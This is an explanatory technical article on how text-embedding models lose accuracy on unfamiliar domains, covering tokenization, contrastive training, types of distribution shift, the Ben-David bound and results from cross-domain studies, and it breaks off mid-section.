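# Language model embeddings on unfamiliar data: how errors grow, how stability is tested, and what it is worth commercially

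## What embeddings do, and what it means for data to shift

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a piece of text. Developers train the model that produces it, called an encoder, to give similar numbers to texts with similar meanings. Software can then compare meanings by arithmetic. "Cancel my order" and "stop this purchase" share no words, but their embeddings should be close together. Search engines use embeddings to find documents, classifiers use them to sort messages, and AI assistants use them to look up passages before answering.

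An encoder that works well on news articles may work badly on lease contracts. A distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. A domain is a body of text with its own subject, vocabulary and style. The source domain is the one the model was trained on, and the target domain is the one it is used on.

### From text to numbers

Google's Gemini Embedding 2 is a fairly typical recent encoder. It splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. A transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models, then computes a vector (a list of numbers) for each token, taking the surrounding tokens into account. The encoder averages these vectors and converts the result into a single vector of 3,072 numbers (Shanbhogue, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Gemini Embedding 2*). *Qwen3 Embedding* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes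 a family of encoders from Alibaba that add a marker at the end of the text and keep only that marker's vector instead of averaging.

An embedding model turns a three-word query and a page of a contract into lists of numbers of the same length, so some of the page's detail is lost. *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (Shah, Badhe and Kathrotia, 2026) calls this a representation bottleneck.

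The usual way to compare two embeddings is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (|x| × |y|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. The bottom multiplies their lengths. Suppose embeddings had only three numbers, and the embedding of the query "How do I cancel my order?" was (2, 1, 2). A passage on stopping a purchase before it ships is (1, 2, 2). The top is 2×1 + 1×2 + 2×2 = 8, each vector has length 3, and the similarity is 8/9, or 0.89. A passage on holiday opening hours, at (2, −2, 1), has a similarity of 4/9, or 0.44, so the search system ranks the purchase passage first.

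Similarity scores for related texts from one domain typically fall within a band only 0.05 to 0.10 wide, even when the texts express opposite sentiments, according to *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data* (2026). A score of 0.8 therefore means little by itself. The order of the candidates matters, and when their scores are this close, a small error in one embedding can change that order.

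### How training decides what counts as similar

Developers produce these numbers through contrastive training. They collect pairs of texts that belong together, such as a question and the passage that answers it, and feed them to the encoder in batches. For each question, the passages that belong to the other questions in the batch serve as non-matching examples. Training adjusts the encoder so that matching texts move closer together and non-matching texts move apart. For a query q with matching passage p⁺, it tries to reduce this quantity:

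loss = −log [ exp(sim(q, p⁺)/τ) / Σ exp(sim(q, p)/τ) ]

The sum runs over the matching passage and all the non-matching ones. The constant τ, the "temperature", is a small number that magnifies differences in similarity.

In the cancellation example, with τ at 0.1 and a single non-matching passage, the fraction is 0.99 and the loss about 0.01 if that passage is the one on holiday hours. If it is instead a passage on cancelling a subscription, with a similarity of 0.85, the fraction drops to 0.60 and the loss rises to about 0.5. Nearly all the learning comes from passages like the second, so developers look for "hard negatives", passages that resemble an answer without being one. *Negative Sampling Techniques in Information Retrieval* (2026) warns that a model trained with only easy examples may fail to tell relevant passages from difficult irrelevant ones.

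Shah and colleagues say that a model learns only the distinctions that training forces it to make. Training against random non-matching passages teaches it to separate broad topics and not much more. If the training pairs never required the model to distinguish "the tenant may" from "the tenant shall", there is little reason to expect the embeddings of the two clauses to be far apart.

The training pairs also determine which kind of similarity the encoder measures. Baidya (2026), in *Choosing a Text Embedding Model*, found that models built to place paraphrases together scored competitively on similarity tests but did much worse at search, where a question and its answer are rarely paraphrases of each other.

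### Where errors enter

Embeddings have two main uses, and errors get into them at different places.

In search, the operator cuts documents into passages, embeds each one in advance and stores the embeddings in an index. When a query arrives, the system embeds it and returns the passages with the nearest embeddings. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), those passages go to a language model, which writes an answer from them. Errors can arise when the operator cuts a document in the wrong place, when the encoder embeds a passage or query poorly, and when the language model misreads the passages.

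In *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025) traced such errors through a pipeline modeled on industry practice. One question was why the Philippines is prone to typhoons. The passage with the answer referred only to "the country", so the system scored it as a poor match and left it out. The language model, which could not detect the omission, gave a vague answer about location, climate and topography.

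In *DeclineCraft*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) built a test from the wiki of the video game *Minecraft*. Their search system, which combined embeddings with keyword matching, placed the target passage among its top five results for 91.0% of 700 answerable questions. That figure probably overstates the system's accuracy, because the researchers kept only questions whose answers a similar but more thorough search could find.

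They also asked 300 questions whose answers were not in the collection, which shows what a language model may do when retrieval cannot supply the right passage. One question was how many points of protection copper horse armor gives (the answer is 4). One model replied that the passages did not contain the answer. Another replied that no such item existed and gave its protection as 0. A third, given no retrieved passages, made up a figure of 8.

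A missed passage does not always lead to a wrong answer. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *Sufficient Context* that the leading models of the time still answered correctly in 35–62% of cases where the retrieved text was insufficient, partly because they could draw on what they had learned in training. When that was not enough, they often gave a wrong answer instead of declining. So the rate of search errors is not enough to work out the rate of wrong answers.

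The other main use is classification, in which a developer leaves the encoder's weights unchanged ("frozen") and trains a small classifier, the head, on its embeddings. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024) did this with data on US residents in *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*. They wrote out each person's record as text, converted the text into an embedding of 4,096 numbers, and trained a small network to predict, for instance, whether the person earned at least $50,000 a year.

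If the encoder gives almost the same numbers to two texts that need different labels, the head can hardly separate them. Even when the encoder represents the texts well, the head may draw its dividing line in the wrong place because it was trained on examples from only one domain. A head also returns a label for every input, however strange, unless somebody builds in an option to decline.

### Three ways for data to shift

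Write X for the input, here a text or its embedding, and Y for the right answer, such as a label. The joint distribution P(X,Y) describes how often each combination of input and answer occurs. *Shift Happens* (2021) defines dataset shift, another name for distribution shift, as any change in it:

P_old(X,Y) ≠ P_new(X,Y)

The joint distribution splits into factors in two equivalent ways, where P(Y|X) means the probability of Y given X:

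P(X,Y) = P(X) × P(Y|X) = P(Y) × P(X|Y)

The kinds of shift differ in which factor moves.

In **covariate shift**, the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes, while the right answer for a given input, P(Y|X), stays the same. For example, a retailer might train a complaint classifier on e-mails and then run it on chat messages, which are shorter and full of abbreviations, though what counts as a complaint hasn't changed. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023) cites a real example, Twitter's 2017 increase of its limit from 140 to 280 characters, which changed the texts but not what counts as a positive opinion. Errors can still rise, because the model may have seen few examples like the new inputs.

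In **concept shift**, P(Y|X) itself changes. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) gives the example of a sudden change in the economy or in loan policy. After a lender tightens its rules, its staff refuse an application they would have approved a month earlier. A better encoder does not help, because the text and its embedding are the same as before. The head needs new labels or more information about what changed.

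The third kind is a **change in label frequencies**, P(Y), while the distribution of texts within each class, P(X|Y), stays the same. Refund requests might make up 5% of a shop's messages in October and 20% in January, with the same wording in both months. This changes the odds on every ambiguous message. Suppose a certain phrase occurs in 60% of refund requests and 5% of other messages. In October, a message with that phrase is a refund request with probability (0.05 × 0.60) / (0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.05), or 39%. In January, the probability is 75%. A head still calibrated to October's frequencies will underestimate this probability and miss requests.

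The January example also shows that the categories overlap. The phrase still means the same thing, but P(Y|X) has changed, which formally makes this concept shift. González and colleagues also complain about inconsistent vocabulary, since the literature also calls a change in label frequencies "prior probability shift", "label shift", "target shift" and "global drift", among other names. Comparing two papers on "shift" therefore requires checking which factor each one varied.

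When new inputs lie entirely outside the source data, there are no old answers to compare the new ones with. A classifier trained on kettle reviews, for example, has no established right answer for a clause in a lease. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) states that where inputs have zero probability under the source distribution, the source P(Y|X) is not uniquely defined, and the measured concept shift can take any value. For a truly unfamiliar domain, then, the source data cannot determine how much of a loss comes from new inputs and how much from changed answers.

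Much of the research concerns changes in the inputs, which Zeng and colleagues describe as the dominant kind of shift in vision and language. In tabular data, they find it more common for the same inputs to lead to different answers, because tables often leave out relevant facts. For example, two people with identical records may have different chances of a high income if they live in different states.

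### Scores, and what "stable" could mean

The usual score for search is nDCG@10, short for normalized discounted cumulative gain over the first ten results. Each relevant document in those results adds 1 / log₂(rank + 1) to a total, so documents ranked lower count less. Dividing this total by the highest total any ordering could reach gives a score from 0 to 1. If a collection holds two relevant documents and the system ranks them first and fourth, the score is (1 + 0.43) / (1 + 0.63), or about 0.88.

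| Rank | Relevant? | Credit available | Credit earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | No | 0.63 | 0 |
| 3 | No | 0.50 | 0 |
| 4 | Yes | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 5–10 | No | 0.39 to 0.29 | 0 |

The total is 1.43. A perfect list, with the two documents in first and second place, would score 1.63, so nDCG@10 is 1.43/1.63, or 0.88. When some documents are more relevant than others, testers give more credit for the more relevant ones. They then average the score over all queries, and many multiply it by 100. The best model in Baidya's comparison of search quality averaged 0.638.

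nDCG@10 can be misleading for a RAG system. If the two relevant documents slip to third and fourth place, the score falls to 0.57. If one stays first and the other drops out of the top ten, the score is 0.61. But a system that passes the top five results to the language model gives it both documents in the first case, which scores lower, and only one in the second.

Macro F1 is a common score for classifiers. The F1 score for each class is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of the model's picks for that class that are right, and recall, the share of the class's true cases that the model finds. Macro F1 is the unweighted average of these scores across classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one.

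"Cross-domain stability" has no agreed definition. It roughly means how little a model's performance changes between domains, but the size of the change depends on the comparison. Suppose a classifier scores 0.90 on its source domain and 0.80 on a target domain, where a model trained on target data would score 0.84. The classifier scores 10 points below its source score (the source drop) and 4 points below the model trained on target data (the target drop). Some of the source drop may be due to the target task being harder.

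Tests of stability measure three things. One is a **change of domain**, where a model is trained in one place and tested in another. Zeng and colleagues ran 7,650 such pairings, each from one US state to another.

Another kind of shift is a **change of wording**. In *The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)*, Frank and Afli (2026) use a language model to paraphrase, lengthen, shorten or translate existing test texts, then score the encoder again. They argue that no single number can measure robustness, because an encoder may perform well on paraphrases and badly when the length changes.

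The last is the **gap between public and private test data**. Developers can train on public test sets, or on text very like them, and the resulting scores overstate performance on new data. To limit this contamination, *MMTEB* (Enevoldsen, Chung and colleagues, 2025) left two popular datasets out of its English benchmark because developers so often train on them. *EmbeddingGemma* (Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues, 2025) dropped from its main comparison any model trained on more than a quarter of the benchmark's data. Both precautions rely on public data, so measuring the gap requires a test set that the developers have never seen.

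## Why embeddings fail on text unlike their training data

An encoder can lose accuracy in a new domain in at least four ways. It may split a rare term into pieces that carry little meaning, or give a familiar word its everyday sense when the domain uses it in another. It may also match texts on surface features that happened to work in training, or drop a distinction that training never rewarded. Researchers have tested some of these mechanisms on text, but others are partly or wholly conjecture.

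### Rare terms that break into pieces

An encoder's tokenizer first cuts text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. To build the vocabulary, developers typically start with single characters and repeatedly merge the pairs that occur together most often, until the vocabulary reaches a set size. Common words end up as single tokens, while rare words are split into several. *ChEmbed*, a 2025 paper on chemistry search by Shiraee Kasmaee, Khodadad and colleagues, gives the example of "acetaminophen". The tokenizer of BERT, an early Google language model whose vocabulary many open encoders still use, splits the word into *ace*, *tam*, *ino*, *ph* and *en*. None of these pieces has anything to do with painkillers, so the encoder can recover the meaning only if the whole sequence appeared often enough in its training data.

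This can produce a wrong search result. Suppose a company has an internal product called Quelbrix, and an employee searches for "reset Quelbrix password". Suppose also that each token has a vector of three numbers, that the third number indicates the product, and that the encoder averages these vectors.

| Token | Vector |
|---|---|
| reset | (6, 4, 0) |
| password | (4, 6, 0) |
| quel | (0.3, −0.2, 0.2) |
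| bri | (−0.2, 0.3, 0.1) |
| x | (−0.1, −0.1, 0) |
| **Average (the query's embedding)** | **(2, 2, 0.06)** |

The three pieces of the name almost cancel out. The right page, "Quelbrix: regaining access to a locked account", has the embedding (1, 2, 0.06). A page called "Reset your password for the canteen app" has (2, 2, 0). The canteen page wins, with a cosine similarity of 1.00 against 0.95. Had the encoder learned the name well enough to put a 2 in third place for the query and the Quelbrix page, the right page would have won:

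| Page | Similarity, name almost lost | Similarity, name represented |
|---|---|---|
| Quelbrix account page (right) | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Canteen password page (wrong) | 1.00 | 0.82 |

When the embedding loses the product's name, the right page's score barely changes, but the wrong page's score rises because it is no longer lowered for being about a different product. Real encoders are more complicated, since each token's vector depends on its neighbors and no single number represents "product".

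Ram, Bezalel and colleagues (2022), in *What Are You Token About?*, found something similar in real encoders. They used BERT's word-prediction layer to turn vectors from DPR, an early encoder for question answering, into ranked lists of words. For a passage about a man named Michael Jack, "michael" ranked low even though it was in the passage's title, a problem the researchers call "token amnesia". DPR also failed to find the passage for the question "Where was Michael Jack born?" Token amnesia was more common in passages that DPR missed, but this correlation doesn't show that it caused the misses.

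They also tried to repair the vectors by adding each text's words back in, with more weight on rare words. On EntityQuestions, a set of simple questions about named people, places and things, this raised the share of questions with a correct passage in the top 20 from 49.7% to 65.4%. That makes it more plausible that the lost words caused the failures. BM25, a search method that matches the words themselves and weights them by rarity, still did better, at 71.4%. *Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers* (2021) had already found that embedding search generalizes poorly, especially to rare names.

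The splitting itself may matter less than it appears to. Shiraee Kasmaee and colleagues tested a general encoder on 69,457 paragraphs from chemistry preprints. Their measure, MRR@10, averages 1/rank of the right passage over all queries and counts zero when the passage is outside the top ten. The general encoder scored 0.781. Further training on about 1.7 million chemistry examples raised this to 0.879 with the old tokenizer still in place. Adding 900 chemistry terms to the vocabulary gave scores between 0.869 and 0.882, depending on how the team trained the new tokens. So nearly all the gain came from seeing chemistry in training. (Language models wrote the test queries and nearly all the training queries, which may flatter the trained versions.)

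Comparisons between languages are consistent with the acetaminophen example. *ALEE* (2026) found that encoders tend to do worse in languages whose text a tokenizer splits into more pieces, with correlations between −0.52 and −0.79 on three test sets. But those languages also tend to have little training text, so we can't tell from the correlations whether the splitting itself causes the worse results.

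### Familiar words with another meaning

In contract law, "consideration" means what each side gives in return for the other's promise, rather than careful thought, its everyday meaning. If a lawyer searches a company's files for "consideration for the amendment", an encoder trained mostly on web text might place the query near passages about people thinking an amendment over. The search would then return the minutes of a meeting instead of the clause on payment. The tokenizer keeps "consideration" whole, so the input doesn't look unusual.

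This mechanism is conjecture inferred from how encoders learn, and the closest experiments concern pieces of words. The effect may also be milder than it sounds, because transformers take the surrounding words into account. If a paragraph also mentions promises and payment, the encoder probably represents "consideration" closer to its legal sense. A four-word query gives the encoder much less context.

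The nearest evidence comes from Oh, Park and colleagues (2025). *Incorporating Domain Knowledge into Materials Tokenization* points out that standard tokenizers split "germanium", a chemical element, into *german* and *-ium*, so the model receives a rare term as a familiar, unrelated word plus a suffix. The researchers trained the same kind of encoder on the same 150,000 materials-science papers, changing only the tokenizer. With a tokenizer designed to keep the names of materials intact, the encoder's macro F1 across seven tasks was 57.9 out of 100, compared with 52.9 with the standard method. The effect is much larger than in chemistry search, perhaps because this tokenizer was used from the start of training. But the experiment does not separate the effect of misleading pieces, like *german*, from the effect of pieces that are merely uninformative.

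### Surface cues that stand in for relevance

Contrastive training rewards anything that separates the matching passage from the others in the batch. If the others answer unrelated questions, the words a passage shares with the question are often enough to identify it. Ram and colleagues looked at the words that a question shares with its correct passage. Training on question–passage pairs raised the proportion of these words that ranked among the top 20 on the passage's list from 8% to 53%.

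*Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (Fayyaz et al., 2025) examines how encoders score documents when such cues do not coincide with the answer. Each test used 250 queries and compared the scores of paired documents that differed in one respect. Encoders gave higher scores to documents that were shorter, put the relevant sentence first, repeated the name in the query or spelled it exactly as the query did.

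They then made encoders choose between a document with these cues and a document with the answer. One query asked who published the video game *Assassin's Creed Unity*. The first document repeated the title and added only that the game had received mixed reviews. The second named the publisher, Ubisoft, in a sentence inside a text about a town in Nigeria. In tests of this kind, even the best encoders chose the document with the answer less than 10% of the time. This was a stress test of older encoders, such as Contriever and Dragon+, and few real documents look like the one about the Nigerian town, so the figure does not estimate everyday error.

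The experiment did not move encoders from one domain to another, so it is an inference that a cue can work in the source domain and fail in the target domain. In a factory's maintenance log, for example, every entry may repeat the machine's name, and the long entries may be the ones with a diagnosis. An encoder that gives higher scores to short texts that repeat the name would then favor the wrong entries.

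*LUCid* (2026) reports a related problem in newer encoders, which do worse when the useful passage is on a different topic from the request. For example, someone may ask for a restaurant when the relevant fact is a nut allergy they mentioned months ago. Stronger encoders, including ones trained on labeled search data, degraded much as the older Contriever did. The paper suggests that the cause is the training data, in which the relevant passage is nearly always also the most similar in topic.

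### Distinctions that training never required

*Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* (Robinson, Sun and colleagues, 2021) provides a mathematical counterpart to Shah and colleagues' point that a model learns only the distinctions training forces it to make. Under simplified conditions, with independent features and unlimited non-matching examples, the paper proves that for any given feature, an encoder that keeps it and an encoder that discards it can both reach the lowest possible contrastive loss. Reaching that loss is therefore no evidence that an encoder has kept a particular feature.

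They also proved that if all the examples being compared share the same value of a feature, every encoder that minimizes the loss discards that feature. This is a drawback of hard negatives. When every passage in a batch is about cancelling something, the encoder must represent what the customer is cancelling, but representing that the text is about cancelling does not reduce the loss. In their experiments, harder examples improved the representation of shape and texture but worsened that of color. Those experiments used images, so applying the result to text is an inference.

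*Dense Retrievers Can Fail on Simple Queries* (2025) tested encoders on 404 short Chinese queries over 3,024 image captions. The query "purple flower" returned captions about purple butterflies. The best encoder, with 7 billion parameters, had an nDCG@10 of 86.6 out of 100, while people scored 97.8 on a sample. A model with 0.1 billion parameters beat one from the same family with 1.5 billion, so size was not the main factor.

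The paper attributes this to the queries in common training sets, which describe a passage only coarsely. To test this, the researchers had language models write keywords and summaries for a set of captions, and trained a small encoder on them. Its score rose from 78.9 to 91.8, above that of the 7-billion-parameter model, but its score for finding videos by title fell from 69.9 to 65.2. Much as in the image experiments, learning one distinction made the encoder worse at another. For example, an encoder trained on keywords and asked for season 2 of the television show *Alone* could give too much weight to the season and too little to the show.

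Small differences in wording can matter a lot in such cases. *Dense X Retrieval* (2023) describes a question about Super Bowl 50 whose top result was about Super Bowl 5.

At least some of the failure on unfamiliar domains comes from the encoder's capacity and training, rather than from the limited room in a single vector. *Probabilistic Relevance Decisions for Semantic Retrieval* (2026) cites earlier work in which larger encoders, trained in several stages, did better on unfamiliar domains while still producing a single vector of fixed size.

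### The Ben-David bound

The mechanisms so far concern individual texts. For a classifier's overall error rate, the standard theoretical result comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. Take a frozen encoder and a set H of heads that a developer could train on it, such as all linear ones. For a task with two classes, every head h in H satisfies

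target error(h) ≤ source error(h) + ½ d + λ

The full theorem has one more term, for the uncertainty in estimating d from a limited sample.

The **source error** is the share of source texts that h gets wrong. The **divergence**, d, measures how differently the heads in H can behave in the two domains. Two heads may disagree more often on texts from one domain than on texts from the other, and ½ d is the largest such difference in disagreement rate for any pair, so it lies between 0 and 1. The last term, **λ**, is the sum of the source and target error rates for the single head that makes this sum smallest.

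Suppose a head trained to spot complaints is wrong on 5% of e-mails, and a company wants to use it on chat messages. The two heads whose rate of disagreement changes most between e-mails and chats disagree on 10% of e-mails and 30% of chats, so ½ d is 0.20. The head with the lowest combined error is wrong on 3% of e-mails and 4% of chats, so λ is 0.07. The company's head is therefore wrong on at most 0.05 + 0.20 + 0.07, or 32%, of chats.

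The same numbers show why the bound holds. On e-mails, the trained head and the best shared head can disagree on at most 5% + 3% = 8% of messages, because at least one of them must be wrong whenever they differ. Moving to chats can raise their disagreement by at most 20 points, to 28%. The shared head is wrong on 4% of chats, so the trained head is wrong on at most 28% + 4% = 32%.

λ is hard for practitioners to estimate because doing so requires labels from the target domain. Ben-David and colleagues concede that anyone with enough of those labels would not need to adapt a source classifier. In their experiments on Amazon product reviews, they assumed that λ was negligible because words of praise and complaint mostly keep their meaning from one product to another.

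A developer can estimate the divergence without labels by training a classifier to tell source texts from target texts. If the classifier's error rate is e, the estimate of ½ d is 1 − 2e. The estimate is 0 if the classifier does no better than chance (e = 0.5) and 1 if it makes no errors. This estimate tends to be too low, because it is a lower bound on the divergence in the theorem.

Even so, the bound is often too large to be useful. Shiraee Kasmaee and colleagues trained a simple classifier to separate chemistry preprints from encyclopedic chemistry texts by their embeddings. It was right 95.6% of the time, which puts ½ d at about 0.91. For a head trained on one kind of text and used on the other, the bound would guarantee only an error rate of at most 91%, while a coin toss is wrong 50% of the time. The head might still do very well, because the bound is only an upper limit and two domains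 can be easy to tell apart in ways unrelated to the task.

Ben-David and colleagues had the same difficulty. With clothing reviews as the target, the estimated distance from book and DVD reviews was by itself well above 0.5, and they write that their plots are not "meant to be numerical proxies for the true error." The order of the distances was more informative, because more distant source domains did lead to higher error. Estimating divergence may therefore help a developer choose between source domains, but it can't predict an error rate or identify the texts a model will misclassify. The theorem also covers only classification, so it doesn't guarantee anything about the ranking of search results.

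### Why making two domains look alike is not enough

Alignment methods, such as DANN and those based on MMD, reduce d in the bound by training the encoder to make source and target embeddings hard to tell apart. They cannot fix concept shift, where the right answer for the same text changes.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the bound as "not a magic transfer theorem". For example, suppose a lender changes its rules so that 30% of applications now get the opposite decision. The applications stay the same, so the divergence is zero. On each affected application, any head is wrong under either the old rules or the new ones, so λ is at least 0.30. A head that was perfect under the old rules is now wrong 30% of the time, and alignment can't help because there is no divergence to remove.

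A better training method would not help either if it used the same data. A second lender could have the same past decisions and the same new applications but have kept its old rules. A training program given only the past decisions and the new, unlabeled applications would receive identical data from both lenders, so it would have to return the same head for both, and that head would be wrong for at least one of them.

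Alignment can even create a new conflict. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) shows this with inputs that are single numbers spread evenly over a range.

| | Source domain | Target domain |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs before alignment | −1 to 0 | 1 to 2 |
| Right label is 1 when the input is | above −0.5 | below 1.5 |
| Inputs after alignment | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
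| Right label is 1 when the input is | above 0.5 | below 0.5 |

Before alignment, answering 1 for anything between −0.5 and 1.5 is perfect in both domains. Alignment moves the source inputs up by 1 and the target inputs down by 1, so that they overlap exactly. Each number now has opposite labels in the two domains. Any head's error rates on the two domains therefore add up to 100%, which raises λ from 0 to 1, and a head that is perfect on the source domain is wrong on every target input.

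Something similar could happen with reviews. "Unpredictable" is praise for a film's plot but a complaint about a car's steering. If an encoder removes every sign of whether a review is about a film or a car, it also removes the information the head needs to interpret "unpredictable".

Differences in label frequencies cause trouble too. Take the shop where refund requests make up 5% of messages in October and 20% in January. If the embeddings from both months have exactly the same distribution, any head must flag the same share of messages in each month. A head that flags 5% in January misses at least 15% of all messages, and one that flags 20% in October raises false alarms on at least 15%. Anything in between splits the damage, so the two error rates add up to at least 15 points. Zhao and colleagues prove a more general version:

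source error + target error ≥ ½ (d_Y − d_Z)²

Here d_Y is the Jensen–Shannon distance between the two label distributions, and d_Z is the same distance between the two embedding distributions. Both range from 0 to 1. The result applies when d_Y is at least as large as d_Z. Better alignment lowers d_Z, which raises the minimum error. The formula gives a loose lower bound on the error, only about 2% for the refund example.

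The researchers used DANN to adapt classifiers between three collections of digit images with different label frequencies. Accuracy on the target images rose quickly for fewer than ten iterations and then slowly fell, while accuracy on the source images kept improving. This matches the theory, but the experiments tested only one method, and only on images.

Alignment can still help. Zhao and colleagues also prove that if the right answers agree across domains, a low source error and closely matched inputs guarantee a low target error. But checking whether the answers agree requires labels from the target domain.

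### Why the failure is silent

An embedding search always returns a result, because the encoder produces a vector for any string, including a misspelled part number or text in a language that was rare in its training data, and some passage is always nearest to that vector. With a lexical method such as BM25, a search for "Quelbrix" alone gives every document a score of zero if none contains the word, and the user can see that nothing matched.

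The similarity score does not reliably warn of failure. In the invented example, the wrong page scored 1.00. Shiraee Kasmaee and colleagues found that pairs of chemistry passages had an average similarity of 0.570 in their general encoder, and 0.030 after it was trained on chemistry. A score of 0.57 would thus be unremarkable before that training but a sign of a close match after it. A minimum score chosen using familiar text may therefore not work on unfamiliar text.

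In a RAG system, the error can be even harder to notice because the language model can write a fluent answer from the wrong passage. When Fayyaz and colleagues gave language models the misleading documents that the encoders had ranked higher, performance was 34% worse than with no documents.

Routine testing may not catch the problem either. A tianpan.co blog post, *The Retrieval Corpus Whose Jargon Your Embeddings Model Never Saw in Training*, describes an unnamed team that built a search over its product catalog. The team tested it on queries from the previous month's search logs and got a recall of 0.91, meaning that the top ten results contained 91% of the relevant items. Three weeks after launch, customers were complaining that searches for exact part numbers returned plausible but wrong parts. The story is an unverifiable illustration, but the flaw in the test is a real risk. Search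 logs consist mostly of common terms, and people stop searching for part numbers once they learn that the search box can't handle them. The post recommends building the test from the rarest terms in the documents instead.

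## How much accuracy classifiers lose in a new domain

The basic test of a classifier's stability is to train it on one domain and test it on another. With several domains, a researcher can do this for every pair and put the scores in a table. The diagonal holds each classifier's score on new texts from its own domain, and the other cells hold its scores on the other domains.

### Source drop and target drop

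Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, argue that most researchers read only part of this table. Their invented example has three domains:

| | Tested on A | Tested on B | Tested on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trained on A** | 90 | 75 | 75 |
| **Trained on B** | 95 | 80 | 65 |
| **Trained on C** | 80 | 75 | 70 |

A model trained on domain A scores 90 on A and 75 on domain B, a drop of 15 points. A model trained on B scores 80 on B, so 10 of those points are lost because B is harder and 5 because the first model was trained on a different domain. The model trained on A also scores 75 on domain C, but a model trained on C scores only 70 there, so training on C instead would have lowered the score by 5 points.

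Write S(A→B) for the score of a model trained on A and tested on B. Then

source drop = S(A→A) − S(A→B)

target drop = S(B→B) − S(A→B)

Subtracting the second from the first leaves S(A→A) − S(B→B). This compares two models, each tested in the domain it was trained on, so it reflects how hard the domains are, not how well the models transfer.

| Move | Source drop | Target drop |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | 15 | 5 |
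| A to C | 15 | −5 |
| B to C | 15 | 5 |
| B to A | −15 | −5 |
| C to A | −10 | 10 |
| C to B | −5 | 5 |
| **Average** | **2.5** | **2.5** |

The two averages are equal because every domain serves as source and as target equally often. A researcher who tested only the moves to a harder domain, the first three rows, would report an average source drop of 15 points, while the average target drop for the same moves is 1.7. The source drop can also understate the loss. The model trained on C gains 10 points when it moves to A, but a model trained on A would score another 10 points higher.

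A model trained on another domain can outperform one trained on the target domain. Calderon and colleagues give the example of a model trained on elementary math and tested on graduate-level problems. If those problems are too hard for a model to learn anything from them, the model trained on elementary math may score higher than one trained on graduate-level problems, because it can solve the few easy ones.

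Which drop matters depends on the decision. A company that needs 85% accuracy but gets 75% has a problem whatever the cause. The target drop estimates how much of the lost accuracy the company could recover by labeling data from the new domain. Measuring it requires enough of those labels to train a second model, so most users see only the source drop.

### Results from 14,000 domain shifts

Calderon and colleagues then ran the test on real data, with 21 models and more than 14,000 shifts. They used seven tasks, including sentiment analysis and summarization, and divided each into five or six domains. For sentiment, the domains were reviews of appliances, beauty products, books, games, software and airlines.

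They fine-tuned some of the models, training the weights of both the encoder and the head on the source domain. They gave the others, large language models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2, an instruction and four worked examples from the source domain ("few-shot" prompting). Neither setup trains a head on a frozen encoder, so the results are only a rough guide to how such heads perform.

These are the F1 scores, out of 100, of one fine-tuned model, the large version of RoBERTa:

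| Task | Average, own domain | Average, other domains | Worst source drop | Worst target drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 95.8 | 92.8 | 13.9 | 19.8 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 89.3 | 87.8 | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Question answering | 82.0 | 81.7 | 6.0 | 2.5 |
| Aspect-based sentiment | 73.3 | 49.4 | 35.3 | 32.4 |

On three of the four tasks, the average loss was 3 points or less, but the worst pair of domains lost several times as much. The loss was large on the fourth task, aspect-based sentiment, which requires a model to find both the opinion and what it is about, such as a laptop's battery or a restaurant's soup. This may be because the words for what reviewers comment on change almost completely between domains.

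The few-shot models generally lost less. In a smaller comparison on three domains per task, the best fine-tuned model fell from 95.5 to 91.7 on sentiment, while GPT-4 fell from 95.2 to 94.7. On aspect-based sentiment, the fine-tuned model fell from 74.4 to 47.2 and GPT-4 from 51.0 to 47.9. GPT-4's drop on the second task was smaller mainly because it started with a much lower score, and in the new domains the two models scored almost the same. The researchers suggest that few-shot models depend less on the source domain because their weights aren't tuned to it. GPT-4 and Llama 2 are several generations old, so the size of these gaps is weak evidence about current models.

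GPT-4's results on aspect-based sentiment are also a real example of the thought experiment. Its worst source drop was 28.9 points, but its worst target drop was 6.9, so most of the apparent failure came from the new domain being harder.

Among fine-tuned models, differences in difficulty between domains explained 75–96% of the variation in source drop on five of the seven tasks. They explained only 34% and 27% on the two sentiment tasks, so harder domains weren't the main reason for the losses there, which were the largest on average.

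The source score was a poor predictor of the target score. For fine-tuned models, the correlation between the two across pairs of domains ranged from −0.28 to 0.31, depending on the task. Each correlation was calculated within a single model, so a better model may still do better in every domain. The distance between domains, which the Ben-David bound relies on, helped predict the target drop for some tasks. Differences in word frequencies had a correlation of 0.73 with the drop for sentiment and 0.54 for aspect-based sentiment, but between 0.02 and 0.38 for the other five tasks.

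### From one US state to another

Zeng and colleagues did use heads on a frozen encoder. Their data came from a US census survey covering the 50 states and Puerto Rico. The heads predicted income, whether people aged 18 to 35 still lived at the same address as a year before, and whether people on low incomes had public health insurance. Training in each of the 51 places and testing in the other 50 gives 2,550 pairs per task, or 7,650 in total.

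Each person's text consisted of a one-sentence task description and a list of details in the form "The [feature name] is [value]". Each pair supplied 20,000 source records for training and 20,000 target records for testing. The main competing methods used the table's columns directly. They included gradient-boosted trees, which add up the results of many small decision trees and are usually hard to beat on tabular data.

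With so many pairs, an average can hide which method usually wins, so Zeng and colleagues also report a measure called FractionBest:

FractionBest = (pairs this method wins by more than 1 point) / (pairs any method wins by more than 1 point)

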